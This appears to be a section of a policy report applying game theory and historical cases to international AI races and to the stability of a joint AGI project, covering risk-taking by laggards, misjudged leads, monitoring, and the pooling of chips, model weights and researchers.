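A competitor that is behind can have reason to gamble even when nobody's job is at stake. Suppose a state is six months behind its rival on average, and the gap varies by chance, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of three months. The state has about a 2 percent chance of finishing first. A riskier research method might set it back another two months on average but raise the standard deviation to ten months. Its chance of winning would rise to 21 percent, even though it would finish later on average. If only the leader used that method, the leader's chance of winning would fall from 98 to 66 percent.

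*Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson, 2004) studies two players who can choose how much chance affects their relative position but not their average progress. Patient players play it safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. Under some conditions, both take risks while the race is close, and one of them soon becomes dominant. *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* similarly advises contestants in general to maximize variability when in a weak position and minimize it when in a strong one.

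In *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000), a player that is far behind takes risks because it has more to gain by catching up than to lose by falling further back. Each player in the model chooses between two lines of research. If both choose the same one, they succeed or fail together and the gap stays the same, so the laggard wants to do something different from the leader. When one line is slightly more promising, the laggard chooses it less often than the leader does, and on average the laggard falls further behind. Cabral compares this to a two-boat sailing race, in which the leading boat tries to stay on the same course as the one behind.

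In these models, the worst a laggard can do is finish a distant second. In an AI race, a laggard that cuts corners could also cause a catastrophe, which may be much worse than losing.

### When cutting corners pays

Suppose that cutting corners raises the weak member's odds from 0.20 to 0.35, but also raises the chance of catastrophe from 15 to 40 percent. The gamble is then worth:

0.60 × (0.35 × 100 + 0.65 × 10) − 0.40 × 100 − 5 = −20.1

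This is much worse than the 3.8 it would get from a careful solo program. But a government might consider defeat as bad as a catastrophe, for example because it expects the winner to conquer its country. In that case L is −100 instead of 10:

| The member's choice | L = 10 | L = −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay, and the others stay too | 33 | 33 |
| Stay, while the others race | −6.5 | −100 |
| Leave and race carefully | 3.8 | −71 |
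| Leave and cut corners | −20.1 | −63 |

When L is −100, every result except a safe win is equally bad. Cutting corners raises the chance of a safe win from 17 to 21 percent, so it is the better way to race. When L is 10, cutting corners is worse, because it also turns many tolerable defeats into catastrophes. The two ways of racing are equally good when L is about −72.

Fear of defeat alone doesn't justify the gamble, though. Cutting corners lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 85 to 60 percent, so the member's chance of winning has to rise by at least 42 percent in relative terms to compensate. A member with a 0.20 chance would need to get above 0.28, and one with a 0.60 chance would need to get above 0.85. A member whose chance is already above 0.71 could never make up the loss. Weak members have the most room to improve their chances, so they are the most likely to gain from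 this kind of gamble.

If the others stay, staying is still worth 33, far more than either way of racing. A member that sees defeat as a catastrophe would leave and cut corners only if it thought the others were less than about 28 percent likely to stay. That threshold is barely higher than the 26 percent when L is 10. Seeing defeat this way has little effect on whether the member leaves, but makes it much more dangerous if it does.

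The leader in Downs and Rocke's account might be an exception. If voters would remove a leader for accepting a minor place in the project, staying could be almost as bad for that leader as defeat. A project could reduce this danger by giving its weaker members successes they can show at home.

The other members have a strong interest in preventing the gamble. Suppose they race as a single side, face the usual cost of 5, and still value second place at 10. When the weak member cuts corners, it gains 8 and their payoff falls from 49.7 to −3.9. They could prevent this by making defeat less frightening. If a convincing promise not to conquer the loser raised L above −72, the weak member would race carefully.

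The 40 percent figure is invented, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

### Why laggards often give up

Research on patent races often finds that competitors who fall behind try less hard or quit rather than gamble. Economists call this the discouragement effect. Konrad's *Dynamic Contests* (2010) finds it in several kinds of contest and uses it to explain why competitors often spend much less in total than the prize is worth.

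*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that even a tiny head start can drive a rival out. In its simplest model, two firms gain experience at the same rate, and experience makes a discovery more likely. Both would lose money if they stayed in the race until the end. The firm that started earlier always has more experience, so it would be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a competitor. The follower would then have to quit. Foreseeing this, it quits at the start, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's.

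The follower may keep going if it has a chance of taking the lead. For example, if the research has two stages, the follower might get lucky and finish the first stage before the leader. It would then be the favorite, and the former leader might quit.

A risky method can provide that chance. Andrews (2016), in *Two Ways to the Top*, gives the example of Bednorz and Müller, two IBM researchers in Zurich who were looking for materials that superconduct at higher temperatures. Most scientists in the 1980s expected to find them among organic compounds. Neither researcher was an expert in those, and catching up would have taken a lot of work, so they tried perovskites, an unlikely class of materials, and beat the record by a wide margin. In Andrews' model, a firm with only the standard method reduces its effort as it falls further behind, because catching up gets more expensive. If it also has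 a long-shot method that costs the same however far behind it is, it eventually switches to that method and no longer reduces its effort as the gap grows.

A lagging state can also cut corners on safety without the leader's chips or experience, but it may gain nothing if the leader does the same.

*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) combines gambling and discouragement in one model. Two competitors spend resources to stay in a race, and only the one in front can win at any given moment. Each can make steady progress or try a risky method. A follower that only makes steady progress will never catch a leader that does the same, so it has to gamble or quit. It gambles if the gap is small enough, however poor the risky method is, and quits if the gap is larger.

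A bigger prize makes the follower gamble from further behind. Suppose the risky method is as fast on average as the steady one, and the leader's expected winnings are twice its running costs. By Liu's formulas, if the prize is made five times as large, the follower doesn't quit until the gap is 2.8 times as wide. A winner-take-all race to AGI could therefore lead some states to gamble when they would otherwise have given up. If the risky method is somewhat faster on average, the leader also uses it when the follower is close to quitting, to push the follower out of the race.

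Quitting is also less attractive in an AGI race than in a patent race. A firm that quits a patent race stops paying for research and loses nothing more, while a state that quits an AGI race is still affected by who wins. In the running example, a member with a 0.20 chance of winning whose partners are already racing would give up if a solo program cost more than about 15. If it saw defeat as a catastrophe, it would give up only if the cost exceeded 42.

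Models of races between states also suggest that the size of the gap matters. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that states compete less when they learn that they are far apart in capability, and cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lagging state uses a risky technology while still behind only if it is fairly capable and its rivalry with the leader is bitter.

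By these standards, a member with odds of 0.20 might be too weak to gamble. A member is more worrying if it is somewhat behind, has a plausible way to get ahead, and expects to be at the winner's mercy if it loses.

### An experiment on falling behind

Laboratory evidence supports the idea that falling behind discourages competitors more than the idea that it makes them gamble. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, participants in a patent race put in the most effort when tied, less when ahead, and the least when behind.

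Fernández Domingos and Han tested a race with a safety choice in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026. Their main analysis covers 338 participants, recruited online, in 172 pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or develop unsafely, advance one and a half steps and earn more. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a bonus worth £2.

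The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The risk depended on how often it had played unsafely, and could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A player that lost the race faced no such risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected people's general attitude to risk to help predict how they played. The results supported neither prediction. Participants played unsafely 56 percent of the time in both groups, and those who chose riskier options in a separate task were no more likely to play unsafely.

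The researchers added the 10 percent group after the first results surprised them. It played unsafely 64 percent of the time, significantly more than the other two. But they recruited this group later, and 69 percent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that leave out the first round and adjust for nationality and other characteristics.

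The other findings come from analyses the researchers didn't plan in advance. The clearest is that people copied their opponents. A player's odds of playing unsafely were roughly twice as high when the opponent had just done so.

The evidence about falling behind is much weaker than the title suggests. Four of the six main regressions include a player's position in the race, but its effect is significant in only one (p = 0.048, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05), and only when both players had just played safely. Among players who had just played unsafely, the estimated effect is reversed, with those who were ahead more likely to play unsafely again. The two simplest regressions also link being ahead with more unsafe play, though not significantly.

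The game also differs from a desperate gamble in an AI race. A player who was behind risked nothing by playing unsafely unless it went on to win, which should have made laggards especially bold. But unsafe play couldn't produce a sudden breakthrough. It gained a follower half a step per round, and only while the leader played safely, so a player far behind late in the game had little hope of catching up.

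Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which players tend to adopt strategies that earn more. It reproduces the broad differences between the groups, but fits best when players' behavior is assumed to be very random. In the version with less randomness, the most successful strategy is to always play unsafely when the maximum risk is 10 percent, to start unsafely and then copy the opponent when it is 60 percent, and to start safely and then copy the opponent when it is 90 percent.

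### Would governments gamble?

The participants could earn at most £5 on top of a fixed payment and had no office to lose, so a leader who expects to lose power has a stronger reason to gamble than they did. But a setback in the experiment hurt only the winner, while an AI catastrophe could kill the leader and everyone the leader cares about. Few leaders would consider losing office as bad as that, so the value of −100 for defeat is more plausible for a government that expects conquest than for one that expects to lose an election.

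Goemans and Fey argue that by the end of 1916, Germany's leaders were so desperate for a good enough peace that they began unrestricted submarine warfare, knowing it would probably bring the United States into the war. Britain understood the danger but was unwilling to offer terms that might have made the gamble unnecessary. The members of an AGI project could make the same mistake by refusing to reassure a partner that is falling behind.

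Goemans and Fey chose this single case to show that their model fits real events, so it can't show how often governments gamble. Germany was also already at war, so it was more like a member whose project has collapsed than one that can still stay. A weak member of a working project has a much better alternative to gambling. It is most likely to gamble if it stops believing the project will last, or if it thinks, rightly or wrongly, that it is falling too far behind to be safe.

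## Overconfidence and private information about who is ahead

A government deciding whether to leave a joint project can rely only on its own estimate of its odds of winning. Suppose the project in the running example has two equally strong members. Each has a 50 percent chance of winning a race but believes its chance is 60 percent. Because this is above the break-even probability of 58 percent, each thinks leaving is worth 34.4, more than the 33 it gets by staying. Both leave, and each gets 26.75 on average.

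Each member overestimated its odds by ten points, but eight would have been enough. If luck typically shifts the gap between two arrival dates by 12 months, a government overestimates its odds by eight points when it thinks it is a little over two months ahead but is actually level. If luck typically shifts the gap by only three months, the government makes the same eight-point error by thinking it is just two or three weeks ahead.

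The project can sometimes keep overconfident members by changing their shares. In the example, a member that believes its odds are p thinks leaving is worth 76.5p − 11.5. The project is worth 66 to the two members together, so no division can keep both if the odds they assign themselves add up to more than about 1.16. If one believes its odds are 0.65 and the other 0.5, shares of 46 and 34 would keep both. If each believes its odds are 0.6, no division would keep both.

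### How both sides can expect to win

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) uses similar arithmetic to explain why states fight. Two states dispute $100, and either can start a war that costs each of them $20. If their chances are even, war is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is sure it would win, each expects war to be worth $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. Fearon quotes Geoffrey Blainey's claim that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength". Political scientists call this the mutual optimism explanation of war.

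Fearon gives three reasons why two governments might disagree about their chances. Leaders can get carried away, for example by believing their soldiers are braver than the enemy's. Analysts can draw different conclusions from the same facts because the world is complicated. Each government may also know something the other doesn't. Fearon argues that only this private information could make two fully rational governments disagree, because with the same information they would reach the same estimate.

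AI experts disagree widely even about public information. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, while Sarah Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. They define the goal differently, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

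Private information can't fully explain a war either, because two governments could compare their secrets, agree on the odds and find a deal that both prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that they don't because each has an incentive to misrepresent what it knows. In the running example, a member of the project gains 9.5 if it persuades its partners to raise its share from 40 to 50, so it has a reason to exaggerate how well it would do alone, and its partners have a reason not to believe it. A member that really plans to leave has the opposite incentive, to look weak so that its partners don't prepare.

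Claims about who is ahead in AI are hard to check. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* notes that satellite images help outsiders estimate the capacity of a rival's data centers, but do not show which algorithms run there or how capable the resulting models are. According to the essay, judging a rival's progress will get harder as developers keep their best models internal for longer, although a government with spies inside the leading project would still know a good deal.

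### What a rival's readiness to race reveals

Fey and Ramsay argue in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) that rational rivals should not both be optimistic for long. In their example, Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. They can then bet on whose number is higher, but only if both agree to bet and pay a small fee each.

If Alice ignored what Bob knows, she would bet whenever she rolled a 4 or more. But Bob would do the same, so if he agrees to bet, he has at least a 4, and Alice can't win with a 4. She should therefore bet only with a 5 or a 6. Bob can work this out too, so a 5 can't win either. A 6 could then only tie with another 6, and a tie costs both of them the fee, so they never bet.

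Two rational members that each put their odds at 0.6 could reason in the same way. If each learned that the other was also ready to leave, it would conclude that the other had good reasons for confidence and lower its own estimate, and both might then stay. But they have to learn this before they act, so this reasoning does little to prevent a member from leaving in secret. A rule requiring notice of withdrawal would give both sides time to reconsider.

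Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object that Fey and Ramsay let either side impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. In the model Slantchev and Tarar defend, one state makes a final offer to an opponent without knowing how strong the opponent is. A generous offer would certainly prevent war, but would give away too much if the opponent is weak. A state confident enough that its opponent is weak therefore offers less, and war follows if the opponent turns out to be strong.

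The same thing could happen in a joint project. Suppose one of the two members may have secretly raised its odds of winning alone to 0.7. If it has, leaving is worth about 42 to it, and it stays only if its share rises from 40 to about 49.5. The larger share would reduce its partner's payoff by about 9. If the strong member left instead, the partner's payoff would fall from 33 to 11.5, a loss of about 21.5. The partner therefore does better by refusing the larger share if it thinks the member is less than about 42 percent likely to be strong. Even a rational partner that knows the risk can therefore mistake a real threat for a bluff and lose the project.

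Fey and Ramsay's later paper, *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (2019), lets either side start a war alone. This is closer to leaving a joint project, which a member can do without its partners' consent. The paper finds that mutual optimism is then never necessary for war, and that the possibility of one optimistic side is enough to create some risk of war.

War can break out even when neither side is optimistic. In one of their examples, two-thirds of states are sound and the rest have a hidden vulnerability. A sound state wins half the time against another sound state and 65 percent of the time against a vulnerable one, so it expects to win 55 percent of the time. If victory is worth 1, peace is worth 0.5 and fighting lowers a state's payoff by 0.1, war is worth only 0.45 to a sound state, less than peace.

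But suppose each sound state expects other sound states to attack. Its choice then matters only if its rival holds back, and a rival that holds back must be vulnerable. Attacking such a rival is worth 0.55, so sound states attack, and they end up fighting one another too. Peace is also an equilibrium in this example, and whether the states fight depends on what they expect of each other. In a joint project, a member could similarly take a partner's loyalty as a sign that the partner has no strong program of its own and would be easy to beat.

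### Misjudged leads

Blainey blames overconfidence on patriotic fervor and on leaders who surround themselves with yes-men. Past wars are weak evidence for this, because every war has a loser who looks overconfident in hindsight, while crises that end peacefully attract less attention. Hidden information can also cause overconfidence. Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War* summarizes research by Bas and Schub, who use the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09 as an example. In their account, Serbia had Russian support but did not know that Austria-Hungary had a secret alliance with Germany, so it underestimated its opponents.

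Governments in technology races have also overestimated their rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped to discourage the United States, but the US Air Force privately believed the Soviets were far ahead, and the Americans hurried to catch up. By 1961, when Washington learned the truth, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965, the United States had more than 1,000. Albert Einstein similarly said after the Second World War that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

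Overestimating a rival can speed up a race that has already begun, but it can also keep a member in a joint project. If a member with even odds overestimated its partners and believed it had only a 40 percent chance of winning, it would value leaving at 19.1 instead of 26.75, so it would have less to gain by going alone.

Opinions about who leads in AI can change quickly when a Chinese model is released. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day, but by November the American lead on Epoch AI's index had tripled. Axios was also premature when it announced in July 2026 that China had erased that lead with Kimi K3. A government that estimated its odds in the week of either release could easily have been wrong by more than the eight points that separate staying from leaving in the example.

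Unreleased models can also lead developers to misjudge who is ahead. Brundage wrote in 2025 that outside testers usually had a few days or weeks with a new model before its release, while two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Released models had therefore probably become a better guide to what companies could do, but a race could reverse this by giving developers more reason to hide their best work. If a developer held a model back for six months, a rival that compared only released models could think it was level when it was six months behind, a gap almost as long as China's average lag.

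### When knowing a rival's strength adds danger

Kreps argues that the long period of uncertainty before AGI is more dangerous than AGI itself, because states that can't see each other's capabilities are likely to miscalculate. She wants rivals to be able to observe things like benchmark results and the scale of training.

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) find that information about who is ahead can make a race more dangerous. In their model, each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80 percent chance of working as intended and a 20 percent chance of causing disaster. A higher μ makes capability matter more relative to corner-cutting,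 because a team can gain at most one point by giving up all its precautions.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues work out how much safety the teams would choose under three assumptions about what they know. By their formulas, the chance of disaster with two teams is:

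| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams don't know even their own capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest because no team has a special reason to gamble. A team that knows only its own capability gambles if it is weak, so the danger is high when both teams are weak, because one of them has to win. When both teams know everything, the danger comes from close races, because the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.2 has only a 20 percent chance of avoiding disaster.

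As capability matters more (higher μ), two teams become less likely to be close in capability, but the chance that both are weak falls even faster. Public information is therefore more dangerous than private information when capability matters a lot. It can be safer when capability matters less and the teams are not bitter enemies. Governments usually know something about their own programs, so in practice the choice is between private and public information.

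#### How decisiveness changes the result

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead use the difference form of the contest success function, in which a higher score only improves a state's odds of winning, and a decisiveness parameter sets by how much. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public information is more dangerous than private information only when this parameter is above about 6.

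At that level, a state that accepts a 15 percent risk of disaster would beat an equal rival that accepts none about 71 percent of the time. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that races alone at the same risk wins 82 or 68 percent of the time, depending on how uncertain the technology is, so reasonable assumptions can put the figure above or below 71 percent. The kind of information also makes only a modest difference in this example. By Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, if the higher score always won, the chance of disaster would be about 49 percent with either kind.

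The result changes because two states that know they are close cut corners only if a slightly higher score greatly improves their odds. When the race becomes less decisive, both quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability usually expect a larger gap from their rival, so they respond less to the change.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude from their model that openness about capabilities is safer early on, when research is uncertain, and secrecy is safer near the end. They compare this with four historical cases. In one, the United States was close behind the Soviet Union and sped up its own program after the Soviets publicly launched Sputnik in 1957. In another, South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases are weak evidence for it.

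AI that does AI research might make the race more decisive, in which case revealing capabilities would become more dangerous as AGI approaches. But in both models the states have already entered the race and choose their safety levels only once, so they can't see a rival slow down and respond by slowing down too.

### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

Fudenberg and Koh study this kind of response in *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, two firms advance at the same speed until they stop for good, and the danger ends only when both have stopped. Because they advance at the same speed, each firm knows how strong its rival is, but it may not know whether the rival has stopped.

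If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point at which a firm would no longer want to continue even if its rival stood still. Either can safely stop there because it knows the other will notice and do the same. With a delay, the firm that stops first loses ground and remains in danger until its rival notices. If detection is slow enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. In one example, a continued race ends in disaster after one unit of time on average, and this equilibrium exists when firms take more than 15 units on average to notice that a rival has stopped. With faster detection, both firms always stop eventually.

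Distrust makes this much harder. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If both stop at once, each gets 10. If both race forever, each expects about 1.2, and a firm that stops while its rival never does expects about 0.7. The table shows a firm's expected payoff from two more cautious approaches if its rival is in fact willing to stop: racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, or stopping first and hoping that its rival follows.

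| Average time to notice a stop | Waiting for proof | Stopping first | What willing firms do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 4.4 | 2.4 | They can stop together, but might race forever |
| 1 | 6.9 | 4.7 | They race forever |
| 0.5 | 8.1 | 6.3 | One can stop and the other follow |

When detection is slow, waiting for proof is dangerous, so two willing firms can agree on a date and both stop. Faster detection makes waiting safer. At an average delay of 1, each firm would rather see proof before it stops, so neither stops and the race ends in disaster. A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore be worse than none. At an average delay of 0.5, detection is fast enough to make stopping first worthwhile, but Fudenberg and Koh can't rule out an equilibrium in which two willing firms race forever. More trust would also solve the problem, since an average delay of 1 would be short enough if the firms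 were certain that both were willing to stop.

These results are consistent with the warnings about openness because they concern a different kind of information. Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. study what happens when states learn how strong their rivals are, which can calm a race or intensify it, depending on how close the states turn out to be. Fudenberg and Koh study what happens when firms can see what their rivals are doing, which a firm needs to know to match a rival's restraint. An agreement could therefore let inspectors confirm that a training run has stopped without revealing how good the resulting model is.

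### What members of a joint project learn about each other

Members of a joint project learn more about each other's capability than they would under most agreements, because their researchers work together. The researchers see one another's methods and can judge one another's skill, so each government learns openly much of what it would otherwise need spies to learn. This can correct the mistake in the running example. If both members learn that their odds are 0.5, not 0.6, both stay.

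Working together can also reveal that one member is stronger than either thought. Suppose both members believe that their odds are even, but one would actually win 70 percent of the time. Both stay until they learn this, at which point leaving is worth about 42 to the stronger member and 11.5 to the weaker one. The project is still worth 66 to them together, so shares of 50 and 30 would keep both, but if the shares are fixed at 40 each, the stronger member leaves. Members who expect a project to reveal their strengths therefore need a way to revise their shares.

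The problem is worse if only one member learns that it is stronger. A government could study the project's methods while hiding the work of its own national laboratories. Its odds of winning a race alone would improve without its partners knowing. If it then demanded a larger share, they might think it was bluffing and refuse.

Members might also accept some differences in strength if the leader shares what it knows. In *The IAEA Solution*, the leader shares some of its discoveries, and the lagging state promises in return not to pursue one technology. When the rewards for being ahead are high, such a deal can prevent a race only for some gaps in strength, so the members would first need to know how far apart they are.

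Information about members' conduct shortens the head start that a member can gain by preparing in secret. In the earlier example, a head start raised a member's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.65, which was enough to make leaving worthwhile. If that advantage built up steadily over a year, partners that discovered the preparations within about six months would keep the member's chance below 0.58. Information about conduct also reassures members that fear being left behind.

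But false alarms can make a member act on that fear and leave. Suppose a member with even odds thinks its partners are 90 percent likely to stay. That is above the 84 percent it needs, so it stays. The project then introduces a monitoring system that detects 90 percent of secret exits but raises an alarm 10 percent of the time when nobody is leaving. After an alarm, the member's confidence that its partners will stay falls to 50 percent, and it leaves.

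Monitoring raises this member's expected payoff from 29.1 to 31.5, because the member is less often left behind. But the chance that the project breaks up rises from 10 to 19 percent, since nearly half of the breakups now follow false alarms. If inspectors could check each alarm before anyone acted on it, and always recognized the false ones, the chance of a breakup would return to 10 percent and the member's expected payoff would rise to 32.

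## Pooling compute and talent to weaken solo options

Monitoring shortens the head start that a member can build in secret, but a member with most of the chips may not need one. The project can weaken such a member's outside option directly by holding resources that it can't take when it leaves.

Suppose a member has 72 of the 100 units of inputs and m is 1. Leaving is worth 43.6 to it, and staying is worth 33. If its partners held 14 of its units and kept them when it left, its chance of winning would fall to 0.58 and it would no longer gain by leaving. If the partners could disable its units but not use them, they would have to disable 34, almost half of what it owns, to deter it. Resources that the partners can keep using therefore deter exit much more than resources they can only switch off.

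### What a leaver could take back

Forethought's proposal covers each of the main inputs:

| Input | How the project would pool it | What a leaver could take |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Half in the United States and half in other founding countries, with kill switches | Those on its territory, unless its partners disable them |
| Model weights | Encrypted and split among the founders | One piece, or a copy made while the model was running |
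| Future chips | Supply commitments to the project | Only chips already delivered |
| Researchers | Recruitment from every member | Its own citizens and anyone else it could hire |
| Algorithms | Project ownership of the intellectual property | Whatever its staff had learned |

If the United States seized the half of the project's chips that are on its territory and had no others, it would have an even chance of winning and would do better by staying. But American companies would still own the chips they use to serve customers, and the government could use those for training if it left. Forethought wants the project's training runs to be perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. If m is 1, a member that left with a third as much compute as the project would have a 25% chance of winning, and one with a tenth as much would have a 9% chance.

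Engineers could also build remote locks into the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) describes two kinds. With multiparty control, chips start a training run only after every party has approved it cryptographically. With remote enforcement, a chip slows down or stops unless it keeps receiving signed permission. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure with a processor that can verify how the owner uses the chip and block forbidden uses.

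These locks don't exist yet in a form that rival governments could rely on. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that creating even one data center that all sides trust might take years of collaboration, because any company along the supply chain could have hidden a weakness in the hardware.

Tracking a chip's location is closer to practical use. In November 2026, Congress was considering a Chip Security Act that would require ways to check whether smugglers had diverted exported chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports a cosponsor's claim that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible. *Basic Problems With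 the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a clause that covers chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. The clause would not cover chips in American data centers, so it would not weaken the strongest solo option.

Locks could also fail for only one member. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares chips that enforce rules with chips that only let members verify one another's conduct. If members rely on verification, they can all drop the rules as soon as they catch a cheater. If the chips enforce the rules, a member that secretly learns to break the locks can ignore the rules while its partners' chips stay locked. It might also block any change to the rules by refusing to sign it. A project that used locks would need to let the remaining members release them without the leaver's signature.

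Forethought suggests protecting the model weights with Shamir's Secret Sharing, which splits a key into pieces. A chosen number of pieces can rebuild the key, and any smaller number reveals nothing about it. In the simplest version, the secret is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one other point on the line. Two points determine the line, but one point is compatible with every possible secret. To require more holders, the scheme uses a curve that takes more points to determine. With nine founders and the proposed two-thirds rule, six would have to agree to decrypt the weights. If one founder left, that founder couldn't decrypt them, but the other eight still could. If four left with their pieces, neither group could.

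Running the model requires decrypted weights, however, and half the chips would be on American soil. A government with physical control of a data center might be able to copy the weights from working machines, so split custody protects a stored model better than a running one. Belfield considers giving members access through a central service or sending the weights to licensed organizations in each country. Local copies may respond faster, but they would let any member leave with a finished model.

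Denying a leaver new chips weakens it gradually. Suppose the member with 72 units leaves and gets no new chips, while its partners' 28 units triple every year, roughly the recent growth rate of world AI capacity. If the compute each side holds when the race ends determines its odds of winning, the leaver's odds fall below break-even after about seven months. A member that expects the race to end sooner can ignore the threat of being cut off. To secure the project's supply, Belfield recommends that governments commit to buying the next generation of chips in advance, because other buyers will already have ordered the current one. Forethought suggests that chipmakers might even sell sufficiently advanced chips only to the project.

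Researchers are harder to keep in a joint project than compute. The halt that MIRI proposes would bar citizens of member states from helping with banned research anywhere. It would also give former AI developers funded jobs in safer fields, making them more expensive for others to hire. A joint project could offer its staff similar jobs, but a legal ban would be less effective because a government that had left to race would not prosecute its own citizens for helping it.

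### Why shared knowledge makes leaving easier

A joint project works better if its members teach one another what they know, but this also prepares each of them to work alone. Suppose three members have different expertise, so that any two of them together use chips twice as effectively as the third would alone. One member has 60 percent of the chips. If it left at the start, its chance of winning would be 60 / (60 + 2 × 40), or 0.43, and leaving would be worth 21.3. After some years in the project, it has learned what the others know, which raises its chance to 0.60 and the value of leaving to 34.4, so it leaves.

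Sharing knowledge also makes the project more productive, which gives members more reason to stay. If sharing raised this member's share from 40 to more than about 41.5, the member would stay. Sharing therefore breaks up a project only if it improves a member's solo program more than it improves the member's return from staying.

The project could instead divide the work so that no member's staff learn all of it. If this leaves the partners 1.5 times as effective per chip as a leaver, the member with 60 percent of the chips has only even odds of winning alone, and it stays as long as its share is worth at least 33.4. The project could lose about a sixth of its value to slower research and still keep this member.

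It is uncertain whether secrecy would do less harm than that. Belfield writes that the strictest security at government facilities involves intrusive vetting, travel restrictions, and work in cramped, windowless rooms without personal devices. Such rules would probably slow research and drive away staff, and secrecy would make it harder for colleagues to notice mistakes.

A departing member's knowledge also goes out of date. The member takes the project's methods as they stood when it left, and its former partners can stop sharing new work the next day. This matters a great deal if AGI is still several breakthroughs away, but very little if the project is almost finished.

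### Who gives up its solo option first

The strongest member has the most to hand over, and it must do so before it knows whether its partners will keep their promises. This is a commitment problem because the partners would like to bind themselves in advance, but nothing stops them from breaking those promises once they have its chips.

The member with 72 units would prefer the project to a race only if its share were more than 51. Suppose its partners offer 55, which makes staying worth 47.25, and ask it to put 30 of its units in data centers on their territory. If they then seize those units and race, it has 42 units left and expects 20.6, compared with 43.6 if it had raced from the start. It should agree only if it is at least 86 percent confident that they won't do this.

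Keeping the pooled chips on the strong member's territory would reassure that member but expose the others. Suppose two members with 50 units each build a shared cluster on one member's territory. If the host seizes the cluster, the host is certain to win, and leaving is worth 65 to it.

Forethought doubts that the United States would accept kill switches that its partners control. It mentions a milder variant in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. In the two-member example, the second member could then destroy its own 50 units to keep the host from using them, but it would have none left and the host would still have 50. The second member would need chips at home to stay in the race, or a switch that disabled the whole cluster to stop the host.

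Spreading the chips across sites makes training less efficient. In an experiment Belfield cites, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train across separate sites. For a joint project among American allies, Belfield would put the clusters in the United States, under American security. The allies could raise concerns or withdraw, but Washington would make the decisions. This might produce AGI sooner, but the member with the best solo option would also get its partners' investment. Forethought's even division of the chips is meant to avoid this, at some loss of efficiency.

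Small, matched contributions reduce the trust needed for the first step. If the strong member first puts only 5 units abroad and its partners seize them, it still expects 39.8 from a race. It can take that step if it is 51 percent confident in its partners, provided their response shows whether they can be trusted with more. The partners would hand over something of similar importance at the same time, so neither side would be exposed for long.

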